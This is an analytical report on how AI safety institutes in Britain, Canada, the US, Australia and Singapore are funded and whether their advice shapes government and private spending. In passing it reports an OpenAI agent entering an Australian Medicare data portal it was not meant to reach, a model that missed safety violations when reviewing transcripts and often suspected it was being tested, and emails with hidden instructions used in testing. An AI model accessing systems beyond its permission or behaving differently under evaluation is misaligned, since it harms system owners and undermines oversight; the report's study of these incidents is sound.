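Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Jiang will apply standard statistical tools for rare events, which testers of language models seldom use. One common tool is importance sampling, in which testers deliberately use more of the inputs that are likely to break the system, then reduce the weight of each failure to match how rare that input is in ordinary use. If emails with hidden instructions are 1,000 times as common in the test as in a hospital's real email, each failure on one counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can save a great many trials. But the testers must know roughly how common the dangerous emails are,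 and the estimate will still miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to look for.

CIFAR announced the award on 19 February 2026, about five months after the deadline. Jiang gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second, along with computing resources and expert support. (CIFAR's headline figure of C$1 million for four such projects assumes that at least some of them continue.)

The UK institute led the call and Canadian public money paid for the work, so the institute's priorities helped direct Canadian research spending. But Canada had already chosen to join the coalition, and CIFAR might well have funded Jiang anyway. If the method works, the institutes could use it in their own evaluations.

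### Canada's programme with CIFAR

Canada announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, before its institute existed. More than half of that sum, C$27 million, went to CIFAR under an agreement that runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to the Government of Canada. CIFAR says it runs a programme for independent researchers, while the National Research Council carries out projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

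Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors planned to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The first awards fit that plan. CIFAR gave ten projects C$100,000 each, according to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* describes two larger awards, one for work on AI's bias against dialects and one for protecting courts from AI-generated evidence.

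*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists some early products, including a study of how reliable 11 leading models are and a project on safeguards for companion chatbots. This is CIFAR's own account, and its headline numbers are totals of experts, projects and dollars, which don't measure whether a court or a chatbot company did anything differently.

CIFAR has also awarded the money slowly. By the end of March 2026, when nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed, it had announced grants of about C$4 million, or 15% of the C$27 million. Some of the remainder presumably pays for running the programme and for longer projects.

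In June 2026, Canada's new national AI strategy pledged another C$50 million to the institute (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) connects the institute's expansion with "transparent evaluations of AI models", so much of the new money may go to testing instead of grants.

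### Singapore's list and the network's pledge

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from China and the United States. The organisers started from the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chairs. They collected comments on a draft before and during the meeting, and published the revised text on 8 May.

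The Singapore Consensus sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work in which rivals share an interest, much as competing aircraft makers exchange safety information. This is useful for diplomats, because an American and a Chinese laboratory could both fund such research without giving away an advantage. The paper is less useful to a funder who can afford only three projects out of thirty, because it does not rank the areas or the subjects within them, estimate costs, or name anyone who should pay.

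No funder appears to have organised a call for proposals around the Singapore Consensus. The UK institute's Alignment Project opened less than three months after it and covers some of the same topics, and Bengio was involved in both. But the institute had already published its own research agenda, so the overlap does not show that it used the Consensus. In January 2026 Singapore announced a public AI research plan of over S$1 billion that includes responsible AI, though it might have done so without the Consensus.

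When the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, several members and two American foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video that people may mistake for real). The US Agency for International Development offered $3.8 million for AI work in partner countries, including work on synthetic content. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia's national science agency pledged about $1.4 million a year.

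The Trump administration closed the American agency in 2025, so its share is in doubt. Each of the other funders controlled its own money, and the network does not appear to have published what they spent.

### The sums beside other AI spending

The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend as much as the whole fund in under two hours.

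The Alignment Project's funding is also small compared with public spending on computing, though the gap is less extreme. In 2025 the British government committed up to £750 million to one supercomputer in Edinburgh, nearly 28 times the Alignment Project's total, which included money from companies and charities. Canada invested up to C$240 million in a computing project for the AI company Cohere, according to Decoder's *Canada invests $240M in Cohere’s AI expansion*.

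*Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts Canada's 2026 AI strategy at C$2.3 billion, while *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) counts about C$2.86 billion in new spending. Canada's AI safety institute gets C$50 million, about 2% of either total, while a regional AI initiative gets ten times as much.

These ratios show how little governments spend on safety research, but they exaggerate the disadvantage, because a supercomputer needs expensive chips and electricity, whereas a mathematician mostly needs a salary and time. Other spending on safety research is a fairer comparison, and the institutes' grants have become small by that measure too. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026), a non-profit founded by Bengio that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. Canada is providing C$150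 million of this (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*), three times what its new strategy gave its own institute.

LawZero had won a British grant from the Alignment Project seven months earlier. There is no sign that it caused the two governments' decision, though it may have reassured them. Bengio was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, and Yoon notes that AI leaders had just issued prominent warnings about existential risk.

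### Can small grants steer a field?

When the Alignment Project began, the forum post said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge", while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called it a "meaningful addition to the ecosystem". The case for considering the fund small has since become stronger. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a philanthropic grant to a single alignment research group. The grant is over four times the size of the British fund, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took more than six months from its launch to make its first awards.

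The funders reply that their grants bring new people into the field. The average grant, around £450,000, can support a small team for a couple of years. Applicants came from 466 institutions, which shows interest, but academics apply for many kinds of funding. It would be stronger evidence if grantees were still working on alignment after their grants ended.

The institute could cheaply test whether its grants change what researchers work on by checking what rejected applicants did next. It turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and many of those were presumably almost as good as the winners. The grants changed little if most of the rejected researchers did the work anyway, but made a real difference if they went back to their old subjects. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and none of the British or Canadian programmes seems to have been independently evaluated. Outside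 experts reviewed the proposals, but that was a check on their quality, not on what the money achieved.

The missing summer round also weakens the institute's influence. A young economist considering a move into alignment needs to know that there will be money in three years, and a fund that opens once and then closes offers little assurance of that.

### Do company partners influence the choice?

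OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth of the total, and the institute also needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the company's models. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not "influence the existing process" and only funds additional projects that had already passed review. OpenAI joined after the call had closed, which supports this claim. The company also argues that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans, in case today's main methods fail.

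This is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI picked the winners, but it is less reassuring about the next funding round. An institute that hopes for another £5.6 million has a reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass the donor, such as whether companies keep their safety promises, even if no one asks it to. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the launch, before researchers had applied. The institute could ease these concerns by publishing reviewers' scores and showing which partner paid for which project.

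Bengio's connection to LawZero, one of the 60 winners, raises a similar question. He sits on the expert board that, according to UK AISI, guides the project's "direction and research focus". Separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a small field, but the institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this one.

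### Frontier risks or everyday harms?

Critics also complain that institutes favour dramatic future risks over harms that people already suffer. The British figures support this complaint. The Alignment Project's funding is nearly seven times the maximum possible cost of the 20 Systemic awards, which include the work on hospitals, courts and workplaces.

The Canadian programme, by contrast, leans towards sociotechnical research. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight projects on subjects such as Indigenous control of data and chatbots whose apparent empathy could distort medical decisions. One team is studying how to certify AI for particular professional roles in fields like healthcare and finance. That could be more useful than most alignment theory to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI agent.

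Governments use AI adoption to justify the grants. At the launch of the Systemic programme, Peter Kyle spoke of "speeding up the adoption of AI" by increasing public trust (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). CIFAR cited studies in which low confidence in AI safety was keeping many Canadian businesses from adopting AI. But the firms Statistics Canada surveyed most often said AI was not relevant to them. The UK institute judged first-stage Alignment Project proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and did not separately assess whether the work would help anyone use AI.

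The funders' best defence is that alignment research is neglected, which was a good argument in July 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the project began. A hospital has its own reasons to pay for a safer booking system, but no customer will pay for a theorem about AI systems that do not exist yet.

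The argument that alignment research is neglected is weaker now that one research group can raise $160 million and two governments have promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Public money may still be useful for alignment, since a few philanthropists could change their minds and Resolution expects some of the next wave of donations to come from fortunes made in AI companies. But if the UK institute wants to fund the most neglected research, its next grants should probably go to the kind of work it funded first, on what happens when ordinary organisations use AI.

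## What budgets and government decisions show about the institutes' influence

An institute that awards its own grants can decide what they fund, but it has to persuade a minister or legislature to approve any other public spending. Governments publish little about how such decisions are made. Several have given their institutes more money, and Britain's prime minister has published a letter from the British institute. But in Britain and Australia, where the institutes' influence is easiest to trace, there is no clear public example of a government paying for something because an institute asked it to.

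### What governments spend on the institutes

In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK institute. In the founding paper that November, it promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. By 2025 the institute's funding was about £66 million a year. Ministers had therefore settled the rough size of its budget before it had much of a record as an adviser.

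The increase in October 2026 is more interesting, because by then the government had seen three years of work. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, set aside £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund. How much the £120 million changes the institute's annual budget depends on the period it covers. Over three years it would come to £40 million a year, a rise of about 60% if it is added to the old budget and a cut if it replaces it. The Prime Minister's Office calls the wider sum "another £500 million", which suggests an addition.

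Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a total package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The Prime Minister's Office counts £500 million from the Budget for safety and cyber defence and £200 million from the last Spending Review, which also makes £700 million. The match may be a coincidence, since only Koopman's figure includes help for technology firms. Adding the two totals would probably count some of the money twice.

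In the United States, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million to set up its institute in the 2024 fiscal year. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million more for 2025, but Congress never passed an ordinary spending law for that year and mostly carried over the old levels. For 2026, Congress again provided up to $10 million, to expand the centre. The UK institute's £66 million a year is nearly nine times that maximum, at the exchange rate used earlier for the Alignment Project.

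| Body | Public funding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million, 2023 | Start-up money for the taskforce |
| UK institute | About £66 million a year by 2025 | All its work |
| UK institute | £120 million, October 2026 | Its part of the Budget package |
| US centre | Up to $10 million, 2024 | Setting up the institute |
| US centre | Up to $10 million, 2026 | Expanding the centre |
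| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million, 2024 | Start-up costs, from existing EU budgets |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years, 2024 | Its own work and the CIFAR programme |
| Canadian institute | Another C$50 million, 2026 | Expansion under the national AI strategy |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million, 2022 | The Digital Trust Centre, its host |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, 2025 | Setting up the institute |
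| IndiaAI Safety Institute | ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), 2024 | The whole "safe and trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission |

These figures are hard to compare because some cover one year and others five, and Singapore's money went to a centre that also had other work. Still, they give a rough idea of priorities. India's safety money is about 0.2% of the ₹10,372 crore its government approved for the whole mission, most of which pays for computing power, start-ups and research.

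A larger budget is only weak evidence that a government follows its institute's advice. A minister may want better tests of AI models but ignore the testers' views on using AI in hospitals or schools. The institute also has more reason to influence its own budget than any other decision, and a British public body normally helps write its department's bid to the Treasury. If the institute did persuade Healey to find £120 million, that would show it can argue for its own funding. The £165 million for biosecurity would be a better sign of wider influence, since the institute studies how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. But Britain had a national biosecurity strategy before the institute existed, and no public account of the Budget connects the laboratory to the institute's findings.

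### Authorised money and real money in Washington

American bills propose larger sums. The June 2026 text of H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice the ceiling in the 2026 appropriation, and the draft Great American AI Act proposes $100 million. Neither would provide any money until Congress appropriated it, and Congress often appropriates less than a bill authorises. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

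A unit as small as the centre seldom has its own line in a spending law. Its share usually appears in an explanatory statement, where the appropriators describe how an agency should divide its money. The Senate committee's statement for 2027 reflects only one chamber's position. The House may want something different, and the figure that counts is the one in the statement that accompanies the final law. Even that statement is mostly guidance, but agencies tend to follow it because they have to ask the same committees for money the next year.

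The centre's funding has not grown with its prominence. Since 2024, two administrations have given it new tasks and members of both parties have written bills to make it permanent, but the ceiling in its appropriation has stayed at $10 million. Jay Obernolte thought even the sum authorised in his own bill was too low. If Congress does provide $20 million, the bill's sponsors and the companies that want a single federal point of contact for testing will deserve as much credit as the centre itself.

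### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is the most prominent advice any institute has published. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote it as the UK institute's directors and dated it Sunday 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day.

The letter contains a good deal of evidence besides the two warnings he read out. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors told him there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. The directors used companies' own figures to show how far those companies had automated their research. OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in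 February.

They also described an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When the model reviewed transcripts that contained known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see a written chain of reasoning. This is a problem for using one AI system to supervise another. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was in a test.

The figures on hacking show why the directors thought the matter urgent. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of cyber task AI could complete by itself had once been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If something doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of

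2^(12/T).

Task length grows about 2.8 times a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times if it doubles every five. Starting from one-hour tasks, a government that planned its defences on the older, eight-month rate would expect tasks of about three hours a year later, when it should expect more than five.

The passages that reporters quoted are all findings and warnings, with no requests for money or a new law. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors as writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". A minister could respond by funding research, restricting companies or waiting for better evidence. In terms of the four steps from test to payment, the public can see a finding reach the prime minister, but it is much harder to see a recommendation.

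### What Burnham announced the next day

Burnham called for international agreement on four principles, which his office describes as guardrails:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
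- **AI for good.** The technology serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three principles closely fit the institute's work. The directors had warned that people could lose the ability to oversee AI, and independent verification is roughly what the institute does. The fourth principle has no obvious source in the quoted parts of the letter. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt the principles in what he calls a Manchester Compact.

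He is unlikely to have derived all four from a letter dated the day before, since governments do not usually draft a diplomatic proposal and a press release and plan a new Cabinet committee on a Sunday evening. The institute had probably been briefing his staff for some time, and the letter stated its view in a form he could publish. His office referred to his conversations with the institute "over recent days", which supports this reading. The government put the letter online about ten minutes after the press release. Later that evening it also published a two-page letter from the prime minister, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

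The order of events rules out some of the links that a reader might otherwise draw:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the letter have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Budget with £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | No |
| Week before 30 November | Cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | No, and it is a rival explanation for what followed |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No, and it is another rival explanation |
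| 29 November | The institute's directors date their letter | – |
| 30 November | Four principles and a Cabinet committee on AI | Partly, perhaps, with earlier private advice |
| 30 November | The institute gets the job of publishing details of new international standards | Quite possibly |
| 30 November | Urgent review of all departments' cyber defences | Probably not, since the government tied it to the attack |
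| 9 December (planned) | National Cyber Action Plan | Unlikely, as the plan must have been in preparation already |

The main documented result for the institute is more work, as it must publish details of the proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Prime Minister Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries and its evaluations to AI companies. His office mentioned no new powers, and no additional money for this work beyond the Budget. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent, so the institute remains as dependent on their consent as before.

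He did promise legislation, but it mostly sets rules for the possible victims of an attack, whereas the letter was about the companies that build the models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, toughens the rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies and extends them to data centres. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will add a commitment to review whether its own services should also come under the rules, an understandable response to an attack on the benefits system.

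The case for the letter's influence is stronger than the missing money suggests. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in early October that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Seven weeks later, the prime minister had publicly committed to human control as the core principle. The institute may have settled an argument inside the government, but other things happened in those seven weeks, and those present at the discussions have not said what changed his mind.

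### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

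The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then carried out a review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is unusually clear that the incident "triggered" the review. It concluded that OpenAI had told the government too late and in the wrong way. It also found that agencies had good procedures for attacks by criminals or foreign states, but that those procedures were not designed for an AI agent that goes somewhere it should not. Uncertainty over whether the incident was anything new delayed the wider policy questions.

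The department's executive summary does not mention the AI Safety Institute. It names the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents, and calls for better information sharing between that office and the technical agencies. A review can leave out people who helped with it, so the omission is only modest evidence that the institute played a small part. It is still surprising, because the institute's main jobs are monitoring advanced AI and advising ministers on where the law may need to change, and this was the most serious test of that work so far.

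The government accepted 18 recommendations and plans to set up a regulator. How much each acceptance commits the government to depends on the recommendation's wording. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times and "explore" staff exchanges with AI companies. The government can do both without introducing either measure, and neither recommendation comes with funding. A regulator would be a much firmer commitment, but only once it has a legal basis and a budget.

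One recommendation does concern private investment, but it came from the prime minister's own department, PM&C. The department advised the government to keep encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, in order to "maximise leverage" over them. The reasoning is that a company with staff and laboratories in the country has more to lose if it ignores the government. That may work, but it could also give companies leverage over the government, because a minister may hesitate to punish a company that has just opened a laboratory in a marginal constituency.

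Australia's recent history makes it easier than usual to separate the effect of advice from the effect of events. In September 2024, after consulting experts, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In December 2025 it dropped the idea in its National AI Plan, choosing to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. Within a year it was planning a regulator. The case for binding rules was already available when ministers dropped the guardrails, but in 2026 an American company's AI agent got into a government health system. The institute may have helped ministers understand the incident, but the incident itself looks like the main cause of the change in policy.

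### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is the best British example of advice that did lead to spending on AI adoption. Each step from the advice to the spending is fairly well documented, and the advice did not come from the institute.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write the plan in July 2024. Clifford made 50 recommendations, including that Britain increase the capacity of its public AI research computers at least twentyfold by 2030. He proposed that government departments follow a sequence called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" for public services, in which they look for useful AI tools, try them quickly on a small scale and then spread the ones that work. He also wanted AI champions for particular industries to find out what was stopping firms from using AI and deal with it, which comes close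 to giving them a duty to look for barriers to adoption.

The government published its response on the same day and said it would take forward all 50. In the Spending Review of June 2025 it allotted £2 billion to the plan. Here an outside observer can follow the whole route from a named adviser's recommendation to a decision and then to a budget. (The last step is less complete, because an allocation is still only permission to spend.)

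Clifford recommended that the government continue to support the institute and expand its research on evaluations, basic safety and society's resilience to AI. He also proposed more money for assurance tools, including an expansion of the institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants, arguing that better assurance would increase trust and adoption. The government agreed to this too, but no second round of the grants appears to have opened. The institute funded other programmes instead, mainly on alignment.

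The institute could have influenced the plan less visibly, through Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit and was vice-chair of the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. He knew its work well and thought highly of it. But his experience as an investor could explain most of what he wrote about computers, talent and start-ups, and the recommendations on adoption would look much the same if the institute had never existed.

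HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the government's October 2026 package as a way to bring the opportunities of AI to "every postcode", help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats. The institute's evidence is mainly relevant to the last of these aims.

### A parliamentary committee asks for more

*Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for a legal right of access to models. If ministers accepted this recommendation, it would change the institute's position more than any recent Budget has.

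The institute's legal powers are hard to separate from its resources. An institute that works by consent can choose a few models and study them closely. If the law required companies to submit every model above some threshold, the institute would have to examine all of them on time and be ready to defend its conclusions against the companies' lawyers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though companies pay more, but a larger and more legalistic job might be harder to recruit for. If the institute gained a right of access without more money, it could end up with a backlog of models and less time for each.

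The committee cannot spend money or change the law. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so the reply should come around January 2027. The government's reasons will matter as well as its answer. The institute said in its October guidance to developers that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them. If ministers propose compulsory access, they will be going further than the institute has in public, and the committee will have a stronger claim than the institute to have influenced them. The institute may, however, have told ministers something different in private.

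### Why it is hard to give anyone the credit

Several causes were pushing governments in the same direction in late 2026. Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had become prime minister only in July, and Healey was presenting his first autumn Budget, so both had reason to want new policies of their own. AI company leaders were also asking for some form of regulation. Any of these could have led to a Cabinet committee on AI, even without a letter from the institute.

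The institute's influence also overlaps with that of the AI companies. The directors' evidence on automated research came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive the day before the date on the letter. If he was persuaded that AI companies would soon have AI building its successors, it is impossible to say how much the institute persuaded him and how much the companies did. An institute that depends on companies for access will often be in this position because its information starts with them, though it can add value by checking what they report.

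A simple calculation shows why timing alone proves so little. Let the odds that the advice made a difference be the probability that it did, divided by the probability that it did not. After a decision, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the decision if the advice mattered ÷ chance of the decision anyway)

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that the letter mattered, and thinks a Cabinet committee had a 90% chance of being created if it did and a 60% chance if it didn't, given the cyber-attack. The committee's creation then raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the government had instead done something more specific, with the same 90% chance if the letter mattered but only a 5% chance otherwise, the odds would rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. These percentages are invented, but in real cases too, a decision is much stronger evidence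 of influence if it was unlikely to happen without the advice.

The UK institute and the US centre may have more influence than outsiders can detect, because they can advise their governments privately. The UK institute is part of the government, so its staff can brief ministers in meetings and papers that nobody outside will see for years. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold material about policymaking unless the public interest favours release. The US centre has been reporting informally to the White House and has stopped publishing its research.

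Governments also choose which advice to release. Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter on the day it supported his announcement. If the institute had written that his new policy was a mistake, the letter would probably have gone unpublished. Published examples therefore tend to make an institute look more influential than it is. Much of its real influence stays hidden, which has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

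The UK institute's influence is hard to judge because it has made few public recommendations, so nobody can check whether ministers followed them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the institute's first report on AI trends in December 2025, explained that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. The report instead offered findings, such as that testers took several hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier model. Limiting itself to findings protects the institute's reputation for neutrality.

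It is fairly plausible that the UK institute influenced other governments' decisions to set up similar organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have done so, often with British help and partly because of the institute's success. Some would surely have created a testing body anyway as AI became more important. But soon after Bletchley, several copied the name, the lack of regulatory powers and the emphasis on technical tests, and copying on that scale would be less likely without the institute's influence. This shows influence on how governments study AI, but very little about what else they buy.

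### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence of an institute's influence would be a detail that could only have come from the institute. For example, an institute might advise hospitals to put a fixed control on every outgoing message from an AI agent and estimate the cost at £40 million, and a health minister might then announce £40 million for exactly that. Other people might have wanted safer hospitals, but few would have chosen the same control and the same sum. A general promise of "more money for AI safety" would not contain a detail that could be traced to the institute.

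A government's change of course would also be strong evidence of an institute's influence, provided nothing else happened at the same time that could explain it. Australia changed course, but after a public incident. A better example would be a government that publicly rejected a policy, then adopted it after receiving new test results when nothing else relevant was happening. The evidence would be stronger still if companies opposed the decision and it had no obvious political benefit, since lobbying and elections could not easily explain it.

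Treasuries already collect some documents that could show the institutes' influence. A British department that wants to spend a large sum normally has to write a business case, which compares the options and gives the evidence for the preferred one. If the business case for the new biosecurity laboratory relies on the institute's tests, publishing that part would be better evidence of the institute's influence than speeches are. Parts of it might have to stay secret, but a list of the evidence used would reveal little to anyone planning an attack.

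The institutes could also keep a public record of their recommendations and what became of them. The US Government Accountability Office tracks each of its recommendations until the agency has carried it out or the matter has lapsed. The institutes' record would have to include refusals. If an institute made 30 recommendations and ministers adopted six, listing only those six would overstate its influence. An institute that depends on ministers for its budget may be reluctant to publish the other 24, so Parliament or Congress would probably have to require it.

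Someone then has to check whether the money was spent. The £120 million for the UK institute is a promise until it appears as spending in the government's accounts, and the same applies to any sum for Australia's regulator. Most people have forgotten the announcement by the time departments publish their accounts, months after the financial year ends.

Comparing countries may eventually help show the institutes' influence. PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed similar incidents outside Australia. Researchers could examine whether governments with a safety institute responded sooner than those without one, or chose different measures. The comparison would be rough, because the countries with institutes are mostly rich and already interested in AI.

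The standards due before the Miami meeting will offer a simpler test of the institute's influence. The institute is to publish its details before the G20 governments discuss them. If the governments later adopt an unusual definition or threshold from the institute's text, anyone will be able to see this by comparing the two documents.

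## What evidence there is of influence on private investment

No company, insurer or investor appears to have published a decision clearly based on an institute's test. The best evidence comes from NIST's older work on cybersecurity, where voluntary standards ended up in contracts. This shows how an institute could influence private spending on AI, but not that any has done so.

| Route | Who acts | What they would read | Public evidence for AI so far |
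|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | Government and corporate buyers | Standards and test methods named in a contract | An agreement to develop methods |
| Bank supervision | Examiners, then banks | Guidance on managing AI risk | A law firm's opinion |
| Choice of model | Software teams and technology chiefs | Published test results | Usage figures, mostly from before the tests came out |
| Insurance | Underwriters | Evaluations of the customer's AI product | Private evaluations only |
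| Disclosure to investors | Developers' lawyers, then investors | Risk factors in a prospectus | Warnings about government action |
| Outside checking | Customers, or lawmakers who require an audit | An auditor's report | Public funding, forecasts and a draft US law |

### Contracts and bank supervision

Since the end of 2017, the US Defense Department has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST security standard. NIST could not enforce the standard, but the department made compliance a condition of selling to it, so suppliers had to spend their own money on it. In November 2025 the department began phasing in compliance checks, many of them by outside assessors.

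The US centre has taken an early step towards something similar for AI. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government. The agreement covers USAi, a platform and "centralized procurement toolbox" for federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre will supply ways to measure security and reliability, guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for checking it afterwards. GSA wants agencies to adopt AI faster and more securely.

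A contracting officer could use these methods to reject a product that tests badly, which would give its maker a reason to pay to fix it. But neither agency appears to have set a pass mark, and no published contract seems to have depended on one of the centre's methods. The most prominent federal decision about an AI supplier in 2026 arose instead from a dispute over permitted uses. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, one group of officials was phasing the models out while another worked to expand agencies' access to them.

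The Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies another reason to follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. A company that discovers its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complies with that guidance. This gives companies an incentive to spend money on compliance, although the guidance is not an institute's test of a model.

Banks may feel similar pressure from their supervisors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that NIST's frameworks "frequently influence supervisory expectations" and purchasing standards, and advised them to comment early on the centre's plans for AI agents. It gave no examples, and law firms can benefit when clients worry about future rules. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2024 the council of US bank supervisors announced that it would retire its own assessment tool and pointed banks to NIST's cybersecurity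 framework, among other replacements. If an examiner asked a bank how it tests its AI agents, the centre's guidance would be an obvious thing to cite. No examiner appears to have publicly required it yet.

### Do buyers act on published tests?

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, has made one of the clearest claims that the institutes influence private investment. He wrote to two White House officials in June, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He argued that the centre's work on DeepSeek helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", though he did not name a business that had changed its mind, and he asked the administration to allow publication where possible.

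The usage figures give him little support. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, between January 2025 and that September, when the centre published its critical evaluation. NIST does not seem to have published a comparable figure for the months afterwards. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers, while a student may download it and never run it.

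In early July 2026 Chen and Soni reported that GLM-5.2, released weeks earlier, ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. eWeek's *A New, Cheaper Chinese AI Model Puts New Pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic* put it fifth there and named Z.ai's reported ties to Beijing as an obstacle to wider adoption. The centre had already published critical assessments of DeepSeek's models, so its warnings had evidently not put these developers off Chinese AI altogether. The developers may reasonably have read the warnings as applying only to DeepSeek. OpenRouter's users can also switch models in minutes, and a bank's technology chief might be far more cautious than they are.

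The centre finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A researcher could look for an effect by comparing GLM-5.2 with a similar Chinese model that the centre had not assessed:

effect = (G after − G before) − (C after − C before)

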